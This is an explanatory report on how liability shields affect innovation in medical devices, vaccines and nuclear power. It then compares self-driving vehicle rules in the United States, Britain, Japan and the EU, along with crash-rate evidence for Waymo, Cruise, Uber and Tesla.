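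Congress responded with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998. It lets suppliers of raw materials and components get out of implant lawsuits early if they did not help design or make the implant and what they supplied was not defective. Patients can still sue the company that made the implant. Four or five years later, implant patenting had returned to its earlier level relative to other devices. Galasso and Luo call this evidence only suggestive, because implant makers had also found new suppliers and offered existing ones better insurance.

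Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices were worth $4.1 billion a year or more, but this does not show whether patients were worse off overall, because the figure does not fully account for injuries that some of those devices might have caused.

### When patients sue the maker

Suits against a device's manufacturer have a smaller and more temporary effect. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2026) examined 45 leading medical device firms from 1995 to 2020. It matched each firm's applications to sell new devices with mass lawsuits that federal courts had grouped together. These lawsuits lasted about seven years on average.

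In the 2024 version, a firm facing such litigation was about 40% less likely in a given year to apply to sell a new device in the affected category. The drop for rival firms in that category was about half as large. Neither group cut back on applications in other categories, and the sued firms did not patent less. Applications recovered around the second year after the litigation ended.

This timing suggests that firms were waiting for the cases to finish. In some states a plaintiff's lawyer can present a redesign as evidence that the old design was defective, which Unison said it feared. If firms were waiting for this reason, shorter court cases would bring new devices to patients sooner without reducing anybody's right to compensation.

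Firms also seem to have made safer devices. Devices introduced during litigation had fewer reported problems than earlier ones, and a smaller share of the reports involved injury or death. The improvement was larger for devices introduced after it ended. Firms filed more safety-related patents while the cases were under way. The main weakness is that nobody knows how many patients used each device, so Galasso and Luo could not calculate a harm rate. Reports might have fallen because fewer patients used the devices, or because doctors avoided using them on their sickest patients.

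Two changes in regulation helped to test whether litigation was the cause. From 1999 to 2019 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, let makers of about 100 types of device file some reports of malfunctions and injuries in an unpublished database, which received 5.8 million of them. Only reports that the public could see made lawsuits more likely. Galasso and Luo used this difference to estimate the effect of litigation and again found fewer new products. The test is imperfect, because published reports can also discourage doctors from using a device even if nobody sues. It does show that liability depends on disclosure, so a government that lightens reporting duties may also reduce lawsuits.

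The other change, the Supreme Court's 2008 decision in *Riegel v. Medtronic*, barred patients from bringing most state-law claims over devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review. Lawsuits over those devices then fell compared with other high-risk devices. In *Responses to Liability Immunization*, Gentry and McMichael (2020) found that approvals later rose in high-risk product categories relative to low-risk ones, which suggests that the threat of lawsuits had deterred firms. Doctors also changed how they treated patients, in a way consistent with liability moving from manufacturers to doctors. The number of approvals does not show whether the additional devices helped patients or put them at greater risk.

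### Shields that come with a compensation fund

Some shields replace the lawsuit with another source of payment. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps what the nuclear industry must pay for an accident. Each power plant must carry private insurance, and since 1975 all reactor operators have had to contribute to a common pool if an accident costs more than the plant's insurance covers. Congress passed the act because private companies would not build reactors if a single accident could bankrupt them, and insurers would not cover the whole risk.

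The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 limits lawsuits against vaccine makers and pays injured people from a fund, financed by a tax on each dose, without requiring them to prove carelessness. Congress feared shortages because lawsuits had led several makers to stop producing childhood vaccines. The economist Amy Finkelstein studied three policies that favoured vaccines, including this fund, and found 2.5 times as many clinical trials of new vaccines for the affected diseases. Her estimate combines all three policies, so it does not isolate the effect of limiting lawsuits.

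A compensation fund deals with the unfairness of leaving someone like Perez to bear her own losses, and it can pay people who would lose in court. It does less to encourage companies to be careful. A vaccine maker pays the same tax per dose whether its product causes many injuries or few, so keeping vaccines safe is largely up to the FDA. The nuclear pool gives operators somewhat more reason to watch one another, because they all pay when one of them has an accident.

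### Where the studies disagree

Galasso and Luo discuss two earlier studies suggesting that liability can encourage innovation, so the research does not support a general claim that it holds innovation back. Viscusi and Moore (1993) found that large American firms with higher liability insurance costs spent more on research, although this could be because inventive firms sell riskier products. Galasso and Luo's own 2017 study found that medical device patents declined in states that reduced doctors' malpractice liability, probably because doctors then had less reason to pay for safer equipment.

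The results differ largely because liability fell on different parties. DuPont earned almost nothing from jaw joints and could not make them safer, so its cheapest response was to leave the market. A device maker depends on its product and can improve it, so it pauses and then returns. Makers of old aircraft fell in between, since they had designed the planes but could do little about them decades later. The evidence therefore supports shielding distant suppliers and very old products more than shielding firms that design new products.

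Accidents fell when aircraft makers gained protection from lawsuits, while medical devices seemed to improve when their makers faced lawsuits. These findings can both be true because pilots can reduce the risk of a crash themselves, whereas patients can do almost nothing about an implant already inside their bodies. Neither study measures the combined effect of a liability shield on the makers and users of a new product.

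Loosening a safety rule while leaving liability in place may be less risky than removing liability. Research published by the Cato Institute found that reports of harm fell after the FDA moved some devices into its lightest category of regulation, where the *Riegel* shield does not apply. The decline could reflect less diligent reporting by firms, but it is at least consistent with lawsuits continuing to restrain them after the FDA loosened its rules.

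Each of the American shields described here covered an industry that had a safety regulator. The FAA approves aircraft, the FDA reviews implants and vaccines, and a federal commission licenses reactors. The studies therefore provide little evidence about the effects of shielding an industry whose products need no approval before sale.

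## How have self-driving rules changed in the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU?

Driverless cars need no federal approval before sale in the United States. The manufacturer certifies that its vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, the national rules on equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags. None of these standards covers how well software drives. A company that fits automated driving to an ordinary car, with a steering wheel and pedals, can therefore put it on the road without showing federal regulators that it drives safely, although some states require a permit. NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, can order a recall later if it finds a defect.

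In Britain, Japan and the European Union, an authority assesses the vehicle before it enters service. The table compares the rules for Level 4 services, in which the vehicle drives itself without a human driver, but only under set conditions, such as on certain streets or in certain weather.

| | What a firm must show first | Who pays after a crash | What the firm must report |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Its own certificate that the vehicle meets standards that do not test driving | Whoever is liable under state law, usually for carelessness or a defect | Serious crashes within five days, many lesser ones monthly |
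| Britain (pilot scheme) | That the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver | The vehicle's insurer, which can then claim from the company responsible | Collisions and traffic offences, with first notice within 24 hours |
| Japan | That the vehicle meets national standards and the service has a supervised operating plan | The vehicle's operator, unless it can prove three separate defences | Crashes, to the police |
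| European Union | That the system meets EU technical rules, then national conditions for operating it | The vehicle's keeper or insurer under national law, or the producer if there was a defect | Serious safety problems within a month, the rest periodically |

### America's "race with China"

In April 2025 the US Department of Transportation announced a federal framework for automated vehicles, which Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy presented as part of a "race with China". Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Announces First Actions Under Trump Administration’s New Framework* (2025) lists the framework's three principles: the safety of vehicles already on the road, the removal of unnecessary regulatory barriers, and commercial deployment. NHTSA first changed its crash-reporting order and its exemptions for research vehicles.

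Since 2021 an NHTSA order has required firms to report crashes in which automated driving or advanced driver assistance was in use in the 30 seconds before the crash. Some had speculated that the new administration would repeal it, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* (2025). NHTSA kept the order but reduced its requirements from 16 June 2025.

| | Before | After |
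|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, or a pedestrian or cyclist struck | Report within one day, update on the tenth day | Report within five days, no scheduled update |
| Pedestrian or cyclist involved but not struck | Report if the person was injured, was on a damaged vehicle or allegedly contributed to the crash | This no longer triggers a five-day report |
| Lesser crashes involving automated driving | All, monthly | Monthly, leaving out crashes in which another vehicle hit the automated one and did $1,000 of damage or less |
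| A month without crashes | Report confirming this | Nothing |
| One crash known to two firms | Both report | One reports, unless the other has different information |

NHTSA also stopped requiring a crash to be reported solely because a vehicle was towed if the car was using a driver-assistance system that a human must supervise. That requirement now applies only to cars with automated driving systems.

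Dropping duplicate reports loses almost no information. Dropping the monthly reports that firms filed when they had no crashes loses slightly more, because those reports distinguished a firm with no crashes from one that had failed to report them. The narrower rule on pedestrians and cyclists matters more. If a robotaxi hits a pole and flying glass cuts a cyclist who needs no hospital treatment, the firm no longer has to report the injury within five days, though the crash may still appear in its monthly report.

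The time firms save under the new order is too small to matter much in a race with China. NHTSA estimates that the new order takes each firm about 175 hours a year. Even if the old one took twice as long, each firm would save only about one month of one employee's work a year. Firms may care more about publicity, since NHTSA publishes the data and the research on medical devices found that published reports make lawsuits more likely.

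The competitiveness argument is much stronger for the research exemption, because the earlier rule treated domestic manufacturers worse than foreign ones. For years a firm could import a vehicle that did not meet federal standards and use it for research or demonstrations, but the same programme did not cover vehicles built in the United States. Sidley attributes the gap to a complicated statutory history and notes that NHTSA had exempted several hundred imported automated vehicles. Extending the exemption to domestic manufacturers removed their disadvantage.

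The exemption still excludes commercial services. A company that wants to sell rides in a vehicle without pedals needs a different exemption, which has a longer application and covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year. NHTSA has promised to process these applications faster. In January 2025, under the previous administration, it proposed a programme called AV STEP, which would give companies another way to get an exemption if they accepted more federal evaluation. Crowell & Moring could not tell how the new framework would affect that proposal.

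### Removing the brake pedal, adding a driving test

Firms can also avoid the 2,500-vehicle limit on exemptions if NHTSA rewrites its standards, because a vehicle that meets every standard needs no exemption. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed dropping the requirement for a manual brake pedal in driverless vehicles, which would help Tesla introduce its Cybercab, a robotaxi without ordinary controls. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, wants to remove "the design-restricting elements" but keep the same performance requirements, so cars would still have to stop as well as before. Morrison also wants to drop or amend the rules on mirrors and some indirect references to steering wheels.

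The case for this change does not depend on foreign rivals. But the change would reduce NHTSA's control over a new kind of vehicle just as firms began to build it in large numbers, and the stopping distance does not measure that loss. When NHTSA grants an exemption, it can attach conditions and ask for information. A manufacturer that certifies its own car does not have to meet such conditions or provide that information.

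In July 2026 Morrison announced a plan to tighten the rules. NHTSA intends to define "behavioral competencies", meaning what an automated vehicle must be able to do on the road, and write tests for them. It will first ask the public and industry for comments and hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. The plan followed incidents in which Waymo's cars drove through construction zones at speed and failed to stop for school buses. Morrison had also told firms to stop their cars getting in the way of emergency crews. ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026) reports that Representative Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat, introduced a bill that month to set national standards on the same problem.

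If NHTSA completes the plan, American firms will for the first time face a federal test of how their vehicles drive themselves. They may welcome it, since Morrison's stated aim is for manufacturers to know "with certainty" whether their vehicles comply. Under federal vehicle safety law, a national standard overrides any different state standard on the same aspect of a vehicle's performance, so the federal test could replace a stricter state one. Meeting the national standard does not by itself protect a manufacturer from lawsuits.

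Competitiveness was the main reason given publicly for the speed of the American programme. It explains the research exemption well but the lighter crash reporting poorly, and the pedal proposal would make sense without it. The administration still planned a new safety rule after the cars had caused trouble.

### Where the bills in Congress stand

Only Congress, not NHTSA, can raise the exemption limit or stop states from banning driverless vehicles that federal law allows. The main bill, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, would block such bans and require manufacturers to write a safety case, a documented argument that the vehicle is safe enough. Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that states could then no longer prohibit the manufacturer from selling the vehicle. The wording Sidley quotes protects a manufacturer that "develops a safety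 case" and does not mention a regulator approving it. Whether the bill lowers public protection therefore depends largely on how closely anyone checks the safety cases.

A House subcommittee approved the bill in February 2026 by 12 votes to 11. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reports that Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat who had co-sponsored it, withdrew her support and voted against it, but predicted that the parties would eventually agree. According to Legis1's *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills* (2026), every Democrat opposed what they saw as overriding the states too soon. Republicans wanted faster deployment, and the debate focused mainly on the nearly 40,000 road deaths of 2024. Competitiveness was also on the agenda. Brooks (2026), who runs the consumer group Center for Auto Safety, testified in January at a hearing whose title listed the aim to "Cement U.S. Automotive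 Leadership" alongside safety and affordability.

A separate draft by committee chairman Brett Guthrie would raise the exemption limit from 2,500 to 90,000 vehicles a year, according to AlgeriaTech's *A Decade of Failed Attempts Ends With H.R.7390*. Manufacturers could then sell cars without pedals on a commercial scale even if NHTSA's own rule stalled.

Two less contentious bills advanced further. The full committee approved the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act by 48 votes to 1, according to the bill tracker Congress Docket, but only after leaving out any major provision on automated vehicles. The bill would ban imports from any manufacturer "controlled by a foreign adversary", according to Ratchet+Wrench's *House Advances Motor Vehicle Modernization Act of 2026 for Full Vote* (2026).

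The other bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, covers automated trucks and buses. The House transport committee approved it in May 2026 by 62 votes to 2. Peters, Fischer and Little (2026), in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*, describe several provisions that are stricter than current federal law:

- within two years, the Department of Transportation would have to write a standard under which manufacturers show that an automated truck is at least as safe as a human-driven one;
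- a human would have to be on board when the vehicle carries hazardous materials or mainly children;
- remote drivers would need the proper licence, would have to work from inside the United States, and could not exceed truckers' limits on driving hours;
- the department would turn the existing crash-reporting order into a formal rule.

The bill also confirms that federal law displaces state law on the safety of these vehicles. Both parties could accept that, probably because they were getting a federal standard in return.

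None of these committee votes changed the law. In mid-July NACo (2026), the association that represents American counties, still called the truck bill a proposal, and Congress Docket lists the subcommittee vote as the SELF DRIVE Act's latest step. Peters and colleagues doubted that the Senate would act before the November elections. Any bill not passed by 3 January 2027, when this Congress ends, will have to be reintroduced.

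The argument over lawsuits is older than these bills. In 2018 the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, wanted an earlier Senate bill to bar companies from forcing injured passengers into private arbitration, but the bill failed. Carney (2026), in *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, argues that lawyers who profit from crashes are the biggest obstacle to safer cars. The firms have a financial interest too, and the lawyers' motive does not settle whether victims should keep the right to sue. That right matters more in the United States than elsewhere because no federal official tests how the cars drive before they go on the road. The industry's trade association praised the SELF DRIVE Act, and executives of Tesla and Waymo urged the Senate to speed up deployment, according to AlgeriaTech.

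### Britain's new standard, and who pays under it

Britain wrote new rules for driverless vehicles before relaxing any of them. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, ministers must set safety principles so that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. This is a higher standard than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or speeding. The principles must also aim to make British roads safer than they would be without the vehicles.

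Under the Act, a person in the driving seat cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives while it is driving itself, and a company must answer to the regulator for the car's driving instead. Under an older law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if a listed vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. A pedestrian hit by such a car does not have to prove that anyone was careless or that the software was defective. Trudy Perez has to prove carelessness in Arizona, so the British change gives someone in her position more protection.

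Most of Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 will not take effect until late 2027. In June 2025 the government brought forward commercial pilots without a safety driver by a year, to spring 2026. The UK government's *Driving innovation* (2025) justified this by projecting 38,000 jobs and an industry worth £42 billion by 2035, and promised to make the country one of the world leaders in self-driving. It also argued that human error contributes to 88% of road collisions.

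The economic case is weaker than the figures suggest, because they describe the whole industry in 2035, while the decision concerned a one-year head start. The announcement did not include an estimate of what that year was worth or account for the jobs that drivers might lose. The old timetable had not driven British firms abroad either. Wayve, a London company that makes driving software, had already raised more than $1 billion, and firms had been testing cars with safety drivers on British roads since 2015. However, Wayve's chief executive said the earlier date would let the company give priority to Britain, which is some evidence that timing affects where firms launch first.

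Human mistakes are involved in 88% of crashes, but automated vehicles make mistakes of their own, so they will not prevent all of those crashes. Road safety was a real part of the government's case, but it does not explain the hurry, because the full Act would have brought the same benefits a year later. The wish to lead, or at least not to fall behind, probably decided the date, though it did not lower the safety standard.

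### Did the pilots begin?

Britain opened applications to run self-driving taxi and bus-style services on 22 May 2026, according to the UK government's *Passengers one step closer to booking taxi and bus-style self-driving vehicles* (2026). The Vehicle Certification Agency must exempt each vehicle from rules it cannot meet, such as the ban on leaving a vehicle unattended, and the government must list it as capable of driving itself. For paid rides, the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency must then grant a passenger permit, which in London also requires the consent of Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority. Permits can last up to five years, but those for the pilots will last about 12 to 18 months, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport adopted Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations* (2026).

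The Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026) requires a safety case, a safety management system that runs throughout the pilot, insurance, and protection against cyberattacks. Remote staff may advise the vehicle but not drive it. Firms must give notice of safety-related events, including collisions and traffic offences, within 24 hours and report on them within 30 days. Britain chose this one-day deadline less than a year after the United States had abandoned one. The guidance also warns that vehicles without a driver's seat or manual controls are unlikely to be approvable, because British approval rules have not yet been adapted to them. A car like the Cybercab, for which NHTSA is rewriting its standards, would probably fail at the approval stage.

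No driverless service had started in London by the autumn. Uber and Wayve began carrying paying passengers on 3 September, but with a licensed driver in every car. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that TfL licensed the cars as ordinary private hire vehicles. The driver must be ready to intervene and is legally responsible for the whole journey, even while the software is driving. The approval covers up to 15 vehicles for a year, according to the London Assembly, the elected body that scrutinises the mayor. At launch, no operator had completed the first stage of the approval process for driverless services. *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the drivers were still in place on 1 November. The forecast *When will Waymo first offer a paid commercial driverless ride* (FutureSearch,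 2026) reports that Waymo's London tests still had safety drivers late that month.

In *Why driverless taxis aren't coming to London this year*, Kersley (2026) blames the delay on infighting at Transport for London, technical problems and a power struggle at City Hall. If so, the national timetable did not hold firms back, and moving it did little to speed deployment.

Local politicians in London want tighter rules. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) asks the government to let Transport for London, which already licenses taxis, take over granting permits. The committee doubted that safety results from American cities would apply in London. It also found that the cars on trial could not take wheelchairs, and heard from private hire drivers who feared for their livelihoods. In November the mayor, Sadiq Khan, was also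 seeking more powers over robotaxis. On 3 December the Assembly's *Research required on other uses for autonomous vehicle technology* (2026) called for research into using the technology mainly for public transport.

An earlier start helps Britain become a leading market for driverless cars, but foreign firms may gain as much as British ones when the route opens. Waymo and the Chinese company Baidu are both preparing London services, according to the Associated Press' *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026).

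### Japan's shortage of drivers

Japan legalised Level 4 services on 1 April 2023, when amendments to its Road Traffic Act took effect. Until then the law assumed that every vehicle had a driver. An operator now needs two approvals. The transport ministry must find that the vehicle's automated system meets national safety standards, and it sets the conditions under which the vehicle may drive itself. The prefecture's public safety commission, which oversees the local police, must then approve the operating plan. The operator must also appoint a supervisor, who may watch several vehicles remotely and must send help after a crash.

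The commission must also be satisfied that the service will carry people or goods in a way that benefits local residents, and it asks the mayor's opinion on this. That condition fits the need to maintain transport in rural areas, where bus routes are closing for lack of drivers, better than it fits an effort to catch up with American or Chinese robotaxi companies. The driver shortage worsened in April 2024, when a cap on drivers' overtime took effect. Japan's first Level 4 service, in the town of Eiheiji, ran small electric carts along about two kilometres of a former railway line at up to 12 kilometres an hour. It stopped for several months after a cart touched a parked bicycle in October 2023.

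Competitiveness mattered more in Japan's industrial policy than in its traffic law. In 2024 the government set a target for Japanese manufacturers to win about 30% of the world market for cars that depend heavily on software. But Japan has not kept foreign firms out. In 2025 Waymo began preparing a service in Tokyo with a Japanese taxi company.

Japan allowed these services without loosening liability. Under a 1955 law, whoever operates a vehicle for their own benefit, usually its owner or a transport company, must compensate people it injures. The operator avoids liability only by proving that neither it nor the driver was careless, that the victim or a third party was at fault, and that the vehicle had no defect. This is close to strict liability, and in 2018 a transport ministry panel recommended keeping the rule for automated driving. After paying the victim, the insurer can try to recover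 the cost from the manufacturer, but this is difficult if only the manufacturer understands the software.

Criminal law causes a different problem in Japan, where prosecutors can charge individuals whose professional carelessness causes a death, so engineers have a reason to say little after a fatal crash. In May 2024 a panel at the Digital Agency, the government's technology department, recommended clearer safety standards and a system for investigating the causes of crashes separately from any prosecution. Whether this would relax the rules depends on the details. Protecting engineers' statements from use in court could weaken a victim's case, while a duty to hand over driving data would help the victim and everyone who later shares the road with cars running the same software.

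### The EU's limit on numbers

In the EU, a manufacturer must obtain type approval before selling a vehicle, which means a national authority checks the design against common rules. Approval in one member state is valid in all of them. In 2022 the European Commission adopted the first detailed rules for approving fully automated vehicles. They require tests on tracks and roads, a review of the manufacturer's simulations and an audit of how it manages safety. Member states still decide where driverless vehicles may operate. Germany had passed its own law in 2021 allowing them on public roads, with approval of each operating area and a human supervisor who can order the vehicle to stop. The law also doubled the cap on a keeper's liability for deaths and injuries involving an automated vehicle, to €10 million.

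The 2022 rules suggest a target of no more than one death in 10 million hours of driving. By the formula for rare harms, a manufacturer would need about 30 million hours without a death to show with 95% confidence that it had met the target. But the rules also limit approvals to small series, which for passenger cars means 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. If 1,500 cars each drove 12 hours a day, they would take more than four years to reach 30 million hours. Authorities therefore have to rely mainly on tests and simulation. The limit reduces the harm an unsafe design could do, but it also slows the collection of evidence of whether the design is safe.

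The American limit of 2,500 applies only to vehicles that break a federal standard, so a company can put any number of driverless cars on the road if they keep their pedals and steering wheels. The EU limit applies to any car with a driverless system, so building a fleet of several thousand identical cars, as Waymo has in the United States, would take years.

In its March 2025 action plan for the car industry, the Commission promised to ease these limits. It proposed to allow more vehicles and more kinds of use, starting with automated parking, and to set up large cross-border test areas from 2026. Its leading reason was competitiveness, as it wanted European manufacturers to keep up with Chinese and American advances in electric and software-driven cars.

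The limit probably did not cause the lag. The London committee noted in October 2026 that no fully autonomous passenger service had yet started anywhere in Europe, so no such service can have run out of permitted vehicles. The limit could still have discouraged investors from funding the development of a car that could be sold only in small numbers. Differences between national operating rules may matter as much, since a firm whose car is approved in all 27 countries still needs permission to run it in each one. Harmonising those procedures would help firms without reducing what they have to prove about safety.

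## Have self-driving cars done more harm where rules were looser?

American states decide who may operate vehicles on their roads, so self-driving firms have faced very different rules from state to state. Arizona and California are the most useful comparison because companies have run the same cars in both.

### A death in Arizona and a dragging in California

In August 2015 Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, signed an executive order telling state agencies to support self-driving tests. Companies could test without a special permit if a safety driver was on board, and they did not have to report crashes or mileage to the state. California had required permits and crash reports since 2014. When Uber refused to apply for a California permit in December 2016, the state revoked its test cars' registrations, and Uber moved them to Arizona. Ducey welcomed the company and criticised California's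 regulation, making the competitiveness argument between states rather than countries.

On 18 March 2018 one of those cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal body that investigates crashes, found that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly predicted her path. The safety driver was watching a video on a phone.

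On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her in front of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over.

| | Uber in Arizona | Cruise in California |
|---|---|---|
| What the state required | Almost nothing for tests with a safety driver | Permits and crash reports |
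| What the company did wrong | Switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving, and cut the crew from two people to one | Left the dragging out of its crash reports to federal regulators |
| How the state responded | The governor suspended Uber's tests after 8 days | The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits after 22 days |
| What became of the programme | Uber sold it in 2020 | General Motors stopped funding it in 2024 |

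The NTSB mainly blamed the safety driver, but it listed Uber's poor safety management and Arizona's insufficient oversight as contributing causes. A permit might not have saved Herzberg, because California also allowed tests with a single safety driver, but it would have required Uber to describe its driver training and publish how often its drivers had to take over. It is also hard to estimate a death rate from one death. At the death rate of human drivers, a fleet that had driven 2 to 3 million miles, roughly Uber's total, would have had a 2–3% chance of a fatal crash.

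California's stricter rules did not prevent the dragging, but they gave the DMV a permit it could suspend. However, the department said it learned of the dragging from another government agency, not from Cruise. Cruise disputed this but later admitted filing a false report with federal regulators and paid a $500,000 criminal fine.

### How Waymo compares with human drivers

Most studies concern Waymo's cars because Waymo is the only operator that publishes enough mileage to calculate a harm rate. In *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund, reviewed reports on 977 incidents involving driverless cars from several firms. They judged that, of the 736 genuine crashes on public roads, a reasonable person would have told the police about only 22%.

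Waymo publishes and updates its own comparison. It also worked with the reinsurer Swiss Re on a study of liability claims, and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises that study.

| Who did the study | Driverless miles | Human benchmark | Result for Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS | 50 million, 2021–2024 | Police-reported crashes in the same urban areas | 68% fewer crashes, 81% fewer with injuries |
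| Waymo | 271 million, to June 2026 | Police-reported crashes, adjusted for the streets Waymo uses and, for injuries, for unreported crashes | 82% fewer injury crashes, 95% fewer with serious injury or death |
| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25 million | Insurance claims against human drivers | 88% fewer property-damage claims, 92% fewer injury claims |

The reduction in claims was almost as large when the comparison covered only people driving the newest cars, which have more safety equipment. According to Waymo's figures, its cars had about 3 crashes causing serious injury or death, while human drivers would have had about 58.

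Studies disagree about how much safer Waymo is than human drivers in San Francisco. IIHS found Waymo's crash rate only 35% lower there, against 76% lower in Phoenix. *Robotaxis in Phoenix have the lowest crash rate among major US cities* (Archer, 2026) also reported the widest gap in Phoenix. Waymo's figures for injury crashes show the widest gap in San Francisco, at 90%. Most of the difference comes from the human crash rates used for comparison. IIHS puts the human injury-crash rate in Phoenix at 1.33 per million miles. Assuming that 32% of injury crashes go unreported to police raises this to 1.96, almost exactly the 1.95 that Waymo uses. The same correction in San Francisco gives 1.9, but Waymo uses 6.71, probably because it gives more weight to the dense streets where its cars drive. That adjustment is sensible, but the 90% figure depends heavily on it. Without it, Waymo's injury-crash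 rate in San Francisco was still 76% below the human rate in the IIHS data.

Some of the benefit comes from cars being empty. About half of the Waymo cars in the crashes IIHS counted had nobody inside, so fewer people could be hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), an analysis of federal crash reports from all operators, estimates that empty vehicles explain about 42% of the gap between driverless and human-driven cars in how often a crash injures someone. Fewer injuries are a gain whatever the cause, but this part of the gap does not show that the software drives better.

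Robotaxis could also add traffic. Using either Waymo's or IIHS's injury rates, there would still be fewer injury crashes if at least about a fifth of Waymo's miles replaced human driving.

Deaths in crashes involving self-driving cars are still too rare to show whether the cars' death rate is higher than that of human drivers. By the rare-harm formula, a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. Waymo has driven almost that far, but its cars have been involved in fatal crashes. In January 2025, for example, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car.

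IIHS and Waymo both leave freeways out of their comparisons and measure Waymo against all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. The figures therefore don't show that Waymo meets the British standard of a careful and competent driver.

### The same software under different state rules

Waymo's own figures to June 2026 do not show a higher harm rate in Arizona, Texas and Georgia, where rules were looser, than in California.

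| City | State's approach | Million driverless miles | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | Permits and crash reports | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | Permits and crash reports | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 |
| Phoenix | Company certifies that it complies | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 |
| Austin | No state authorisation until May 2026 | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 |
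| Atlanta | No special permit | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 |

Together, the cities in looser states had 0.57 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 0.76 in the California cities. This doesn't show that loose rules are harmless, because Waymo runs much the same software everywhere. Its cars in Phoenix may be as safe as they are partly because the software also has to satisfy California's regulators.

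The gap between Cruise and Waymo, which both operated under California's rules, was much larger. IIHS counted 41 driverless Cruise crashes serious enough to report to the police, nearly all in 2023 and 32 of them in San Francisco. Cruise said that autumn that it had driven about 5 million driverless miles. That would mean about 8 such crashes per million miles, roughly five times Waymo's rate in San Francisco. The estimate is rough because Cruise released little mileage data and may have driven on harder streets, but these problems are unlikely to explain a fivefold difference.

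### Why Tesla is hard to compare

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software drives customers' cars while a human watches. The law treats the human as the driver, so state rules for driverless vehicles do not apply. Tesla also operates a robotaxi service, which began in Austin in June 2025 with safety monitors in the cars.

*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, counts 950 crashes between January and September 2026 in which the company's driver assistance was in use and an airbag inflated. Such crashes rose 186% on city streets and 160% on highways in a year, and Motorhead argues that mileage grew more slowly. Tesla claims that its software has about nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers.

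Neither figure can be compared directly with Waymo's. Drivers who take over in time prevent some crashes that the software would have caused, but bored or overconfident drivers let others happen. Drivers also choose when to switch the software on. City driving, which is harder, grew from 36% to 42% of the software's miles in a year, so the crash rate could rise even if the software drove as well as before on each type of road.

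Tesla's robotaxis are more comparable to Waymo's cars, but they have driven few miles. Fortune (2026) reported 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles, about eight times the human rate. That comparison counts every crash Tesla had to report, however slight, while the human figure of one crash per 500,000 miles leaves out most minor crashes. The human figure also appears to count each collision once, although a typical collision involves nearly two vehicles, so it would understate how often each vehicle crashes.

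A fairer estimate counts only crashes serious enough for the police, which IIHS found to be about a fifth of driverless crash reports. That would leave Tesla with about 3 crashes. Over 800,000 miles, human drivers would have 2.8 at the rate IIHS calculated for Austin, and Waymo would have 1 at its overall rate. At most, Tesla's robotaxis looked about as safe as human drivers, with a monitor there to help. Three crashes are too few to rule out that they were much safer or much more dangerous.

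Tesla also made its record harder to check. It was the only operator to redact every crash description it filed, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes*, and it did not release them until May 2026. Most of the 17 crashes were not the software's fault. EVWire lists an average speed of 5.9 miles per hour, and in several cases another vehicle hit a stopped Tesla.

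State rules affected how Tesla ran its ride service. In 2025 it had no permit for driverless operation in California, so it carried passengers there with a human in the driver's seat. In Austin, the human monitor usually sat on the passenger side.

### The failures of 2026

Waymo's crash rate stayed low while its cars kept making mistakes that few human drivers make.

| Failure | How it came to light | What followed |
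|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses, from autumn 2025 | School-bus cameras in Austin and a bystander's video in Atlanta | Recall in December 2025, but violations continued |
| Driving into flood water in San Antonio, April 2026 | People saw the car in the water | Recall in May |
| Entering closed freeway construction zones, spring 2026 | Passengers' accounts, among others | Recall of nearly 3,900 cars in June, and a pause in freeway trips |
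| Entering closed lanes and trying to pass a police roadblock, October and November 2026 | State officials and another driver's video | California freeway ban and a recall of all 4,488 cars |
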